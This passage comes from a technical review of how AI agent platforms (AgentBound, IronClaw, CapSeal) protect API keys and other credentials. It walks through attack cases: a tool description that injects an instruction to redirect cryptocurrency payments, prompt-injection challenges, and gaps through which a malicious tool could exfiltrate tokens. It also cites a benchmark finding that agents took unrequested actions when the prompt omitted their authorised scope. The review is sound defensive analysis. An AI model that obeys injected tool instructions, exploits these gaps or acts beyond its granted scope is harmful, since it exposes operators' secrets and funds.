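| Accepted | 17.7% | 17 |
| Still under discussion | 4.2% | 4 |
| Rejected | 4.2% | 4 |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which is 17 acceptances out of 21 clear verdicts. With so few verdicts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%. The interval doesn't account for possible differences between developers who answered and those who didn't, a bias Bühler and colleagues acknowledge. If all four manifests under discussion turned out to be wrong, the accuracy would fall to 68%.

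They also report 100% recall, meaning that the generator missed no labels, because no developer pointed out a missing one. This is weak evidence, since some acceptances were as brief as "It's accurate, thanks", and a developer can easily overlook something that isn't on the list.

In a second, more careful check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for the top 48 of these servers, 24 each, at about 20 minutes per server. They compared these with the generated manifests label by label, using 17 labels (presumably because they treated writing and deleting files as one). Of the 17 × 48 = 816 entries, 787 matched, or 96.4%. The generated manifest was identical to the handwritten one for 28 servers and differed by one label for another 14. The worst generated manifest, for the Clerk server, lacked four labels.

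Most of the 816 entries record that a server does *not* need a permission, such as microphone access, and these are easy to get right. If the 48 servers resemble the full set of 296, giving them all the same manifest, with network access, environment variables and file reading, would produce at least 54 errors, or an accuracy of up to 93%. The generator made 29 errors, which is clearly better, but its advantage is smaller than one might expect from its 96.4% accuracy alone.

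The paper's precision and recall also don't match its error counts. Precision is the share of generated labels that were correct, and recall is the share of needed labels that the generator found. Bühler and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, but they also say that 23 of the 29 errors were omissions and 6 were unnecessary labels, which should make recall lower than precision. Averaging the scores by server might explain the mismatch, or they may have swapped a pair of numbers.

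For security, it matters whether the generator omits a needed `env.read` or adds an unnecessary one. An omission makes the server fail, so somebody fixes the manifest, but with an unnecessary label the server still works and probably nobody notices.

### What a reviewer can see

One developer objected that `env.read` should cover only the variables the server uses, not the whole environment. Bühler and colleagues agreed and replied that AgentBox prompts the user for those variables at run time and adds them to the manifest automatically.

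The reply is correct about enforcement, since the server gets only the variables the user approves. But it doesn't help someone who reviews the manifest before installation, such as a security team deciding which servers staff may use. A server that reads a logging setting and a server that reads the company's payment key have the same label. The user sees a variable's name only at launch, in a dialog, while trying to get something done. The format can carry variable names as fixed permissions, but the manifests that developers checked left those out, so the developers' verdicts don't show whether the generator can name the right variables.

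A reviewer who has only the general labels can still question a currency converter that declares permission to record the screen or run shell commands, or a new version that adds labels. But stealing a secret usually requires only access to the secret and a network connection. The percentages above imply that at least 62.7% of the servers declare both `env.read` and `network.client`, so those two labels don't distinguish a malicious server from most of the others.

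Existing formats show that more detail is practical. In the official MCP Registry, the entry for a server for MongoDB's Atlas service lists and describes each environment variable and marks the Atlas client ID as a secret, so a reviewer can see which account is involved. The entry is only a declaration, though, and doesn't confine the server. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission framework for agent skills, gives each manifest entry an effect (allow, confirm or deny) and any constraints, such as keeping file access within the workspace.

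Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. The manifest would list variable names, which reviewers could read in advance, and the container would supply only those variables. AgentBound could already support this if authors had to declare the names.

### The security tests

Bühler and colleagues ran three groups of attacks. In the first, they wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH private key, a file that gives access to remote machines. Running normally, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't open the file.

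The second group was four servers with known attacks from a public dataset. The researchers used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions of these servers. The tests therefore cover servers that become malicious after someone has written a manifest in good faith, but not attackers who also write the manifest.

The third group was Damn Vulnerable MCP, a set of ten deliberately insecure servers for security practice, which DVMCP's *Challenges Guide* describes.

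| Attack in the second or third group | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps and weather servers that secretly contact another address | Yes | The user had not approved the new address |
| Time server that redirects cryptocurrency payments | No | The payment goes through a permitted service |
| WeChat server vulnerable to SQL injection | No | The server needs its database |
| Challenges 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 | Yes | The attacks need files or shell access outside the grant |
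| Challenges 1 and 6 (prompt injection) | No | The attacks act on the model |
| Challenge 7 (token theft) | No | The flaw is in the server's own code |
| Challenge 10 (several attacks combined) | Partly | Some of its steps stay within the grant |

AgentBox therefore blocked eight of these 14 attacks outright and one in part. Bühler and colleagues summarise this as preventing every attack that targets system resources and goes outside the permitted boundaries, which is close to true by definition. The count does show that many published attacks go outside those boundaries, but it is little evidence of how often real attackers would, since both collections were built to demonstrate particular flaws.

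The firewall doesn't stop the redirected payment because it doesn't check the recipient of a transfer. The time server's code is harmless, but its tool description instructs the model to send any cryptocurrency transfer to a "privacy proxy", whose address the attacker supplies. The model then calls a different server, the wallet, with that address as the recipient. The wallet has permission to make transfers and contacts the service it normally uses, so only the recipient has changed. This is a confused deputy attack, with the wallet as the deputy. Running the two servers in separate containers doesn't prevent it, because the model follows the time server's instruction when it calls the wallet.

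In the SQL injection case, crafted input changes the meaning of a database query. The server needs database access to work, so AgentBox can't block the harmful query without blocking the useful ones.

The Google Maps attack is the test that comes closest to showing AgentBound protecting a secret that the server legitimately holds. The altered code built a new address from character codes, so a person skimming the code would see only Google's address. Requests to the Maps service normally carry the operator's API key, so the redirected request would presumably have sent the key to the attacker. AgentBound prevented this by restricting which destinations the server could contact.

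The security experiments did not test access to a named secret. AgentBox blocked access to an SSH key, but the key was a file, so this shows only that the file restrictions work. The feature that most resembles a per-secret grant is permission to read an environment variable, which appears only in the speed measurements. A direct test would set two keys as environment variables on the host, grant the server one of them, and have it look for the other. AgentBox would probably pass, since Docker doesn't copy the host's variables into a container by default.

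Challenge 7, the only one specifically about authentication tokens, was among the failures. According to DVMCP, the server in this challenge stores its tokens for outside services insecurely, and an attacker can extract them through normal use of its tools.

A single tester gave consent in all these experiments and presumably knew which permissions each server needed, so the results apply to well-chosen grants. The experiments don't measure how people respond to such dialogs in practice.

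### Time at start-up and per operation

AgentBox adds a noticeable delay when a server starts and almost none afterwards. Bühler and colleagues timed five servers on a MacBook and on a Linux virtual machine, with and without the sandbox. In their measurements, the sandbox added 89 to 321 milliseconds to start-up on the MacBook and 181 to 433 on Linux, a wider range than they give in the paper's text. The relative increase was largest for the lightest server, Google Maps, which took about five times as long to start on Linux with the sandbox as without it.

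These figures exclude package downloads and installation, so the first start will be slower. Once a server was running, the sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on the MacBook and 0.29 on Linux, across reading a variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching a web page. Speed is not a good reason to avoid this design, because agents usually start a server once per session and a single call to the language model takes much longer than any of these delays.

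### The secret inside the container

Once the user approves `WEATHER_API_KEY`, the weather server can read the key in plain text. AgentBox restricts where the server can connect, but not what it does with the key at an approved address. A compromised server could use up the operator's paid quota at that address, and a credential with broader permissions could allow much more damage.

The key can also leak through the model. A server can include its key in an ordinary tool result, and an injected instruction can then make the model pass the key as an argument to a second server that has different permitted destinations. The key gets out even though each container enforces its own rules correctly. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found the same limit in experiments with per-call permissions, which cannot inspect sensitive content passed as an ordinary argument to an authorised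 destination.

Tighter network rules would reduce the first problem but not solve it, because the server has to reach the service that accepts the key. Solving the second requires credential injection, so that the server never has the key to pass on.

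## IronClaw: tools that use named secrets without reading them

IronClaw is an open-source personal assistant from NEAR AI, a company associated with the NEAR blockchain. It uses credential injection to keep keys in the runtime. A tool describes a web request, and the runtime adds the key before sending the request, so the tool can use a secret without reading it.

IronClaw's add-on tools are WebAssembly modules, which are compiled code that runs inside a host program and can reach the outside world only through functions the host provides. NEAR AI rebuilt IronClaw from scratch for version 1.0.0, released in July 2026. The source code of version 0.24.0, which shows step by step what happens to a secret, predates the rebuild.

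### What a tool can call

IronClaw's *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface* defines six functions that let a tool write a log message, get the time, read a file in the workspace, send a web request, call another tool, or check whether a secret exists. None of them returns a secret's value. Tools start with no permissions, so at first they can do little more than write log messages and get the time.

The `secret-exists` function checks for a secret and returns only true or false. A weather tool can use it to tell the user to set up a key instead of sending a request that would fail. The function returns true only if the secret exists and the tool has access to it, so a tool can't distinguish a secret it wasn't granted from one that doesn't exist.

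The sandbox in IronClaw 0.24.0 has no environment variables and no direct access to files. The runtime also starts a fresh copy of the tool for each call. The `rankaj` skill could not have opened a shared credentials file in this sandbox.

### The weather tool's capabilities file

A tool's manifest is its capabilities file, again in the loose sense of the word. This is how one might look for a weather tool:

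| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed host | `api.openweathermap.org` | Where the tool can send requests |
| Allowed methods | `GET` | Fetching data, but not submitting or deleting it |
| Path prefix | `/data/2.5` | Which part of the service the tool can reach |
| Secret name | `openweather_api_key` | Which secret the runtime adds |
| Location | `X-API-Key` header | Where in the request the secret goes |
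| Host patterns | `api.openweathermap.org` | Which hosts receive the secret |
| Allowed secret names | `openweather_api_key` | Which secrets the tool has permission for |
| Rate limit | 60 a minute, 1,000 an hour | How many requests the tool can send |

The example, taken from third-party documentation for IronClaw, omits the host patterns that version 0.24.0 uses to decide which requests get the key. Unless the program that loads the file fills them in, requests would go out without a key.

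The runtime can put a secret in the standard `Authorization` header, in another header the tool chooses, in a query parameter (a named value at the end of a web address), or in the path of the address. The third-party documentation for IronClaw advises against query parameters when a header would work, because web addresses end up in logs.

A reviewer can learn much more from this file than from AgentBound's general labels, because it names the secret, the service that receives it, and the kind of request. But the operator doesn't approve each entry separately. In the documented procedure, installing the tool copies the capabilities file into place, and the operator then runs a command to enter the key. The sample installation output shows the tool's size and a cryptographic hash but not its permissions. A detailed listing of installed tools shows only `secrets: 1`, so the operator has to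 run a separate `info` command to see which secret the tool uses.

### A permitted request

Suppose the user asks about the weather in Oslo. The tool needs to fetch `/data/2.5/weather?q=Oslo` from the weather service. IronClaw 0.24.0 handles this as follows:

1. Before the tool starts, the runtime decrypts every secret listed under the tool's credentials, except those that go in the path of an address.
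2. The tool passes the runtime a method, an address, headers and a body, without the key.
3. The runtime checks the host, path and method against the tool's allowlist and counts the request towards the rate limit.
4. It scans the text supplied by the tool for anything that looks like a secret.
5. It compares the host with the credential's host patterns and, if they match, adds the `X-API-Key` header.
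6. It looks up the host's IP address and refuses to connect to a private or internal one.
7. It sends the request, scans the body of the response, and returns the response to the tool.

The scan in step 4 comes before the injection in step 5 so that the runtime doesn't mistake its own key for a leak.

If the tool tries to send the forecast to `collector.example` instead, the request fails at step 3, before anything is sent. The tool receives an error that starts with "HTTP not allowed". A `POST` request to the weather service fails at the same step.

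Step 5 adds destination binding, which ties a secret to the hosts that can receive it. Even if the allowlist included a second host, the runtime wouldn't add the weather key to requests for that host. The runtime also doesn't follow redirects for sandboxed tools, so the weather service can't redirect a request and its key to another address.

The binding has one exception. A tool can write a placeholder such as `{TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN}` in an address or a header, and the runtime replaces it with the value of a secret configured for that tool. The runtime doesn't check host patterns when it does this, so if the tool's allowlist has two hosts, the tool can choose which one gets the token. If one of them is an echo service, the tool can read the token in the response.

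Methods and path prefixes also limit actions only roughly. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, accepts both queries and changes as `POST` requests to a single path, so a tool allowed to use it for reading can also make any changes the token permits. A broker that grants specific actions can be more precise.

### A repository token that the tool was not granted

The operator has also stored `github_token` for a repository tool. The weather tool can't request this token by name, because no function exists for that. The allowlist blocks any request the weather tool sends to GitHub.

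In the remaining case, the capabilities file lists `github_token` among its credentials but not among its allowed secret names. According to the third-party documentation for IronClaw, the injection step compares the two lists and returns an `AccessDenied` error, which would be a clear refusal enforced outside the model.

The code that sends requests in IronClaw 0.24.0 decrypts whatever secrets the tool's own credentials section names, without checking them against the list of allowed names. The sandbox module of IronClaw 0.22.0 had an injector with its own error type, but the request code in 0.24.0 uses simpler helper functions from the same file. A sandboxed tool's ordinary web requests therefore don't trigger the `AccessDenied` error, though it may occur elsewhere in the program.

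If a secret is missing, the runtime logs a warning and sends the request without a key. The service rejects it with a 401 or 403 error. The model receives only the authentication failure, which makes it harder for the agent to tell a missing key from a rejected one.

The missing comparison matters most if the tool's author is malicious. Suppose a weather tool's file names `github_token` and gives the attacker's server as both the allowed host and the host pattern. The operator stored the token for the repository tool, but the request code doesn't tie a secret to one tool or to the service that issued it. The runtime would decrypt the token and send it to the attacker, even though the weather tool never reads it. Only a check at installation, or an operator who reads the file, could prevent this.

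Comparing the two lists wouldn't solve this either, because the same author writes both. The operator would have to approve the combination of tool, secret and destination, or attach the permitted destinations to the secret when storing it. Still, the attacker has to declare the theft in a short file that anyone can read before installing the tool, whereas `rankaj` could hide it in a script.

### A response that repeats the key

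If the weather service has a debugging page that repeats the headers of each request, the response will contain the key. The tool can then read the key unless the runtime prevents it.

The runtime's defence is leak detection, which searches text for patterns typical of secrets. The third-party documentation for IronClaw lists seven examples:

| Pattern | What the detector does |
|---|---|
| Keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Stripe, and GitHub tokens | Blocks the whole request or output |
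| "Bearer" followed by a token | Replaces the token with a marker |
| 64 hexadecimal characters | Logs a warning and lets the text through |

An OpenWeather key is normally 32 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, so it matches none of these. The full list in the code may be longer, but any such list will tend to cover well-known services whose keys have a distinctive prefix. The detector would miss an ordinary password, a key from a small provider, or a recognised key that the service had encoded or split across two fields.

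The code in IronClaw 0.24.0 has further gaps. It scans a response only if the body is valid UTF-8, and it doesn't scan the response headers. For patterns whose matches should be replaced, the detector produces a cleaned copy, but the code discards it and returns the original to the tool. A "Bearer" token in the response would therefore reach the tool even though the detector had recognised it.

The runtime has the exact key in memory, so it doesn't need to guess. It already has a function that replaces exact copies of injected secrets, and it applies this function to error messages and recorded requests but not to successful responses. Applying it there would catch the weather key.

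An exact search can miss a secret that has been encoded. In basic authentication, the runtime encodes the username and password together in a header, so if the service repeats that header in its response, a search for the password finds nothing. An exact search also misses secrets that the runtime doesn't know about, such as a token that the user pasted into the chat. Pattern matching can catch these, so the two methods work better together.

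Once a tool has the key, the tool's allowlist still limits where it can send the key directly. But the tool can also include the key in its output to the model. According to IronClaw's *Tool System*, the runtime scans tool output for secrets before it reaches the model. If this second scan uses the same patterns as the first, it will miss the same keys, which could then leak through another tool, as in AgentBound.

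OpenClaw has the same problem. It now has an optional proxy that replaces placeholders with the real secrets, but only for the hosts each secret belongs to. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a permitted service can still send the credential back to the agent.

Pattern matching also produces false alarms. Amazon's documentation uses an example key that looks like a real AWS key, and the third-party documentation for IronClaw lists it as something the detector blocks. A tool that fetches an AWS tutorial could lose the whole page because it contains this example key. According to release notes from IronClaw (2026), version 1.3.0 redacts secrets on their way to the model without rejecting the whole turn, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

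### Wildcards that cover future secrets

The list of allowed secret names can contain wildcards. For example, `openai_*` matches every secret whose name starts with `openai_`, including any the operator adds later.

Suppose an operator installs a summarising tool with permission for `openai_*` when the only matching secret is `openai_key`, which has a small spending limit. Three months later, the operator stores `openai_admin_key` for a different tool. This key can create keys and manage billing, and the summariser's permission now covers it too, without anyone having decided that it should. The operator may have forgotten the wildcard, and no error occurs to remind them.

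IronClaw adds the second key to a request only if the tool's credentials section names that exact secret and its place in the request, so the wildcard alone isn't enough. But an update to the tool could add that entry without changing the list of allowed names, because the wildcard already covers the key. Even a runtime that enforced the list would accept the addition, and a reviewer who compared only the lists would see no difference. The wildcard also permits the tool to test guessed names with `secret-exists` and find out which OpenAI secrets the operator has.

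Hosts can also have wildcards. Third-party documentation for IronClaw gives the example `*.example.com`, which matches any subdomain. This is reasonable if one company controls every subdomain, but some hosting services give each customer their own, so the pattern would match strangers' servers. If both the host patterns and the allowlist were that broad, the key would be sent to any of those servers the tool contacted.

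Exact names add little work by comparison. When a tool needs another secret, the operator edits one line, which is a good time to ask why the tool needs it.

### The shared registry

IronClaw also has a built-in `http` tool that lets the model send web requests directly. The tool gets its credentials from a shared registry that combines the credential settings of all installed sandboxed tools. According to a comment in the IronClaw 0.22.0 code, WebAssembly tools populate the registry and the HTTP tool consumes it, so this sharing is deliberate.

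When the model sends a request to `api.openweathermap.org` through the `http` tool, the runtime finds the weather tool's entry in the registry and adds the weather key. In IronClaw 0.24.0, this code doesn't apply the weather tool's allowlist, which limits requests to `GET` and `/data/2.5`. The runtime still sends the key only to matching hosts, but the model can use it with any of five methods on any path at `api.openweathermap.org`.

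This hardly matters for a weather key, but it would matter for a payment service's key, because an operator might install a tool that only reads invoices and assume that nothing else can use the key. If the four tools in the earlier example ran in IronClaw's sandbox, the `http` tool could use their five secrets too, raising the number of permitted pairs from five to ten.

The main safeguard is that the `http` tool needs approval for any request to a host with stored credentials, even a simple `GET` request, which it can normally send without asking. This is sensible, since a request with a key is riskier than one without. But if the operator has turned on automatic approval, an injected instruction could get the model to send an authenticated request that the original tool's settings forbid.

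The `http` tool also scans for leaks after adding the key. GitHub tokens are on the list of patterns to block, so the detector would presumably stop a request carrying one to GitHub as a suspected leak. The sandbox code avoids this false alarm by scanning before it adds the key. The `http` tool's scanning order may accidentally protect some well-known tokens from misuse through that tool, but keys in formats the detector doesn't recognise would go through.

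The `http` tool also handles redirects differently depending on where the runtime puts the secret. It refuses to follow a redirect if the secret is in a header. If the secret is a query parameter, a plain `GET` request can follow up to three redirects, and the secret reaches another host if the first server copies the parameters into the new address, as many servers do.

A tool's own allowlist therefore applies to only one of the routes by which version 0.24.0 can send a secret:

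| Route | Does the tool's allowlist apply? | Other limits on the destination |
|---|---|---|
| A sandboxed tool sends a request | Yes | No private addresses or redirects |
| A sandboxed tool calls another tool | Not yet supported | – |
| The runtime renews an OAuth login | No | HTTPS only, no private addresses or redirects |
| The model uses the `http` tool | No | HTTPS only, no private addresses |
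| An MCP server sends a request | No | None |

The OAuth route involves a more valuable secret than the others, the refresh token. When an access token expires, the runtime sends the longer-lived refresh token to an address taken from the tool's capabilities file to get a new access token. According to a comment in the code of IronClaw 0.24.0, a malicious tool could supply an internal address to steal the refresh token, and the code rejects such addresses. However, an attacker's public HTTPS server would pass the same checks. In hosted installations, a separate proxy renews the access token and is responsible for checking the address.

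### MCP servers and built-in tools

The largest gap in IronClaw 0.24.0, which its developers acknowledge, is that it cannot prevent MCP servers from leaking their credentials. These servers run as external processes with full access to the system and manage their own credentials. The developers recommend WebAssembly tools for sensitive credentials, such as those for sending email or banking, and MCP servers for prototypes and for services that already have a good server.

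These recommendations conflict when a bank or mail provider already has a good MCP server. Developers have to build a WebAssembly tool in Rust, and the project acknowledges that no ecosystem of ready-made tools exists. Many operators will probably choose the server that already works, which has none of the protections for secrets. An MCP server that runs under the operator's account may also be able to read files belonging to IronClaw and its other tools.

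The built-in tools run outside the WebAssembly sandbox too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18980* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a command injection flaw in the function that rates the risk of shell commands. The flaw affects versions up to 0.29.1, and an exploit is public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16130* (2026) describes a flaw in how the same versions check file paths, which involves following links when writing a file. Exploiting it requires local access. Both flaws score low on the current severity scale, and neither concerns credential injection.

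Shell commands may still affect access to secrets, because the rules are stored in files on the same machine. By default, IronClaw installs tools and their capabilities files in a folder in the user's home directory. The runtime compares a tool's compiled code with a stored hash before loading it, but the third-party documentation describes no such check for the capabilities file. A shell command running under the user's account could presumably add a secret or a destination to that file, and the sandbox would then enforce the altered rules.

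IronClaw stores secrets more securely than OpenClaw, which keeps them in a plain text file. It encrypts each secret with a key derived from a master key, which it normally keeps in the operating system's keychain. This protects the secrets if someone steals a copy of the database, but it does less against malware on the same computer, such as Atomic Stealer, which takes keychain passwords.

### The rebuilt version

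Work on the new generation, which the developers call Reborn, appeared in version 0.28.0 on 7 May 2026. Release notes from IronClaw (2026) list new boundaries for secrets, network access and extension manifests, and a shared outgoing path for web requests from both WebAssembly tools and MCP servers. The shared path could close several of the gaps in version 0.24.0, since the runtime could apply the same destination rules to every caller. This would help only if the runtime identifies which tool made each request and checks that tool's own grant. The notes don't show whether it does.

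Version 1.0.0 followed on 27 July. It includes twelve extensions from NEAR AI, among them GitHub, Gmail and Slack, so operators can connect common services without installing packages from developers they don't know. According to IronClaw's release notes (2026), operators now reach MCP servers through extensions. The new version keeps its master key in the system keychain if there is one. Otherwise it uses a local file, which is less protected from other programs running under the same account.

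No one seems to have independently tested credential injection in either generation of IronClaw. A useful test would be to install two tools with different secrets, then try to use each secret through the other tool, through the `http` tool and through an MCP server.

Operators can't carry their secrets over from the old version to 1.0.0, so they have to reconnect each service. They can replace broad tokens with narrower ones as they do this. Installing 1.0.0 leaves the old data untouched, so the old database holds working credentials until operators delete it or revoke those credentials.

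## CapSeal: a broker that grants specific actions

IronClaw lets a tool use a key without reading it, but its rules cover only the host, the method and the start of the path. A tool using a token with broad rights can still do a lot of damage within those limits. Kenney and colleagues list authorising individual actions among the problems their vault leaves open. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a research prototype that tackles this problem by granting actions instead of secrets.

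The agent asks a broker, a separate trusted process on the same machine, for permission to take one kind of action with one secret. If the broker grants permission, it returns a handle that refers to that permission. The agent sends the handle with each request, and the broker adds the secret and performs the action itself.

### From registration to audit

To the agent, CapSeal looks like a set of ordinary MCP tools. An adapter turns the agent's calls into messages to the broker, which travel over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. There are six stages:

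1. Registration: the adapter opens a session. The broker learns from the operating system which process is at the other end of the socket, so a program can't just claim to be another one.
2. Request: the agent names a secret, a type of action (an HTTP request or an SSH command) and the limits it will accept.
3. Policy decision: the broker checks the request against its policy, which can allow it, deny it or require further approval. If the policy allows it, the broker issues a handle.
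4. Invocation: the agent sends the handle and the contents of the request, with a sequence number, a random value that it uses only once, and a timestamp.
5. Execution: the broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the request fits its limits. It then adds the secret and carries out the action.
6. Audit: the broker records the event in a log that links its entries cryptographically, so that later changes are detectable.

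An agent that asks for a secret the policy doesn't allow gets no handle, so it has nothing to send at the invocation stage. If the broker relies on an outside policy service that doesn't respond, it refuses the request. The broker also refuses any request that exceeds the limits of the agent's handle, before the secret reaches the network.

CapSeal has no manifest like AgentBound's to cap what an agent can ask for, so only the policy does this. The agent states what it needs while it is working and writes the limits itself, so an injected instruction could make it ask for every method on every path. In the SSH request that Jin and colleagues print, the agent has set the field for further approval to "None". A policy that accepted this value would let the agent decide whether anyone checks its work. They print no policy, so it is hard to tell how the broker treats the field.

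### Session-bound handles

A handle works only in the session and over the channel for which the broker issued it, so a leaked handle, unlike a leaked API key, is useless to anyone who finds it. The sequence number, random value and timestamp stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again. This makes the handle closer to a capability in the strict sense than anything in OpenClaw, AgentBound or IronClaw.

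Handles also make it easier to withdraw access, because a CapSeal agent never has a key to copy. It has only the handle, which the broker can cancel immediately. Handles expire and allow a limited number of calls, but one may still stay active for longer than the task requires. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of 39 papers, describes a stricter system, PORTICO, which withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is complete.

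Binding a handle to a session protects against theft but not against a hijacked agent, because the agent follows injected instructions inside the session. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that binds each token to one agent's identity. This broker has the same limit, because a fully hijacked agent can still use its own grant.

The session also belongs to a process, not a tool. If the weather tool and the billing tool reach the broker through one adapter, the broker presumably can't distinguish their requests. To get per-tool grants, an operator would have to run the tools as separate processes with separate sessions.

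### One HTTP request

Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent that requests use of the secret `OPENAI_API_KEY`, with four restrictions, to call a language model through an interface like OpenAI's. A grant that named only the secret would allow everything in the last column, at least if the provider's interface resembles OpenAI's.

| Restriction | Value | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Method | `POST` | Listing stored files with `GET`, or deleting them with `DELETE` |
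| Host | `api.example.com` | Sending the key to an attacker's server |
| Path | `/v1/chat/completions` | Uploading files or starting a training job on the same account |
| Body | Must fit the schema `ChatCompletionRequest.v1` | Fields or values that the schema doesn't permit |

The broker also limits the size of the request and which headers the agent can set, and it rejects any authorization header the agent supplies. Without this last rule, an injected instruction could make the agent use the attacker's API key and send the operator's data to the attacker's account at a permitted host, which a destination limit would not prevent.

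The body schema is the main addition to what IronClaw checks. For example, a schema for GitHub's GraphQL interface could separate queries from changes by listing the exact query texts the agent may send and leaving only the variables open. IronClaw's rules can't make this distinction.

CapSeal uses JSON Type Definition, a simple schema language that can require fields, forbid extra ones and list permitted values. Its only limits on the size of numbers are the fixed ranges of its integer types, so an operator couldn't use it to cap refunds at 500 dollars. It also doesn't restrict the content of free text, so an agent could paste a confidential document into a chat message and the request would still fit the schema.

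Narrow grants also help when nobody is attacking. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a benchmark that measures how often agents take actions nobody asked for. When a sentence stating the authorised scope was removed from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A limit in the broker applies whether or not the prompt states the scope.

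### Why the broker runs SSH commands

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine and run commands there. Users often prove their identity with a private key, which they can keep in a helper program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents). Other programs send the helper a login challenge to sign, so they never read the key. With forwarding, programs on a remote machine can use the helper too.

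This arrangement keeps the key secret but barely restricts its use. By default, any program that can reach the helper's socket can get a signature and log in to any machine that accepts the key. The helper signs during login, before any commands are sent, and it can't inspect the encrypted connection that carries them. It therefore can't allow a status check while refusing a deletion. Jin and colleagues add that restrictions on forwarding are difficult to enforce.

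CapSeal's broker therefore logs in and runs the command itself. It checks the remote host and user, compares the command with an approved prefix, counts the arguments and limits the size of the output. It also compares the remote machine's own key with the one in the grant, in case a different machine is answering to the same name. The drawback is that people who rely on forwarding have to change how they work.

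An approved prefix is an allowlist, which is probably the right choice. ShellSieve, also in the review of 39 papers, used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 command denylists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the denylists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

But the prefix has to be specific. In the request that Jin and colleagues print, the prefix is only `ssh -i`, which opens a connection with a given key file, and the request allows up to three arguments. Those seem to be enough for the key file, the host and any remote command. A more useful prefix would name the remote program, such as `systemctl status`.

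### The security results

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, which they describe only as direct-secret baselines. For both HTTP and SSH, they ran a harmless task, a prompt meant to make the agent reveal the secret, and one meant to make it use the secret outside its limits. Scripts ran the tests with fixed prompts, and the requests went to real HTTP and SSH servers on the local machine. The reported confidence intervals imply about 100 trials for each system and scenario.

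| Outcome | B1 and B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use succeeded (HTTP and SSH) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Harmless task completed (HTTP and SSH) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP result follows from the design, because an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The baselines leaked the key in every trial, which looks more like a script than a language model, since a model would probably refuse sometimes. The paper doesn't name a model. The test therefore supports the claim that CapSeal keeps the key away from the agent, but it provides little evidence about how often prompt injection extracts a key from an agent in normal use. For SSH, the baselines didn't leak the key either, so CapSeal had no leakage to prevent.

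The result for unauthorised use is more disappointing, because restricting use is CapSeal's main contribution. No forbidden request succeeded in the baselines, so the experiment can't show that the restrictions reduced misuse. The scripted agent may never have sent the forbidden requests, or the servers may have rejected them. A better test would first confirm that a forbidden request succeeds with the raw key, perhaps by adding a second path to the test server, and then send the same request through CapSeal.

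CapSeal didn't break two simple tasks, but the grants presumably fitted those tasks, so the completion rate doesn't measure how often a narrow grant would block useful work when an agent needs something its operator didn't expect.

Jin and colleagues also exclude attackers with administrator rights on the local machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace the broker. An attacker could plausibly get those rights on a personal computer. The Mac malware in the ClawHavoc campaign asked users for their system password, which is enough on many Macs. Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the operating system can't read, but the prototype doesn't do this. The prototype also doesn't anchor its log outside the machine, so an administrator could probably replace the whole log without anyone noticing.

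### Delay per request

CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, compared with performing the same action directly. Jin and colleagues measured 500 trials per system and protocol, in ten rounds of 50, with a few warm-up runs before each round. The SSH figures exclude the login, because the researchers opened the connection before they started timing.

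They also timed two other designs, one modelled on CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, and one on ClawKeeper, a set of protections for OpenClaw. The CaMeL-style design added 0.232 milliseconds for HTTP and 0.325 for SSH, and the ClawKeeper-style design added 0.736 and 0.951. Both were simplified reconstructions that ran without a live model, and the original systems check for different things, so CapSeal's lead doesn't mean much. All of these delays are negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes. The measurements don't cover requests that wait for a person's approval, which would take far longer.

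### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens, called macaroons, that carry their own restrictions. The service that will receive the requests keeps a root key K and issues a token with an identifier and a signature, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where HMAC is a keyed one-way function. To make a read-only version, the holder adds the line "operation = read" and replaces the signature with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read"). Anyone who receives the new token can add restrictions in the same way but can't remove existing ones, because they can't compute s₀ from s₁. The service recomputes the chain of signatures from K and checks every restriction against the request. An agent could narrow a token before passing it to another agent, without contacting a broker or the service. But this works only if the service issues macaroons and checks their restrictions,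 whereas CapSeal can restrict an ordinary API key. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief can use it within its restrictions unless a restriction ties it to a particular client.

### Who writes the policy

Macaroons and CapSeal both make narrow permissions possible, but somebody has to choose the limits, and users may not do so. Fly.io, a cloud company, describes itself as the internet's largest user of macaroons. *Operationalizing Macaroons*, by one of its engineers, reports that customers "don't really take advantage of token features", although the company's own engineers use them heavily, for example to lock a token to a single virtual machine.

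Narrow grants take more work. The example assistant with four tools needs five per-secret grants. If each tool performs eight different actions, the operator needs 32 action grants, many with a schema. When a service adds a required field, requests will fail until someone updates the schema. An operator under time pressure may well replace the schema with one that accepts anything.

It is also unclear who should do this work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no developer to set its access policy, only a user who gives it a task and may know nothing about security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 14 of 21 production agent systems let users write policies. These policies are generally written in natural language because formal policy languages are too difficult for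 ordinary users, so the model has to interpret and obey them itself. To avoid relying on the model for this, CapSeal's broker needs exact rules.

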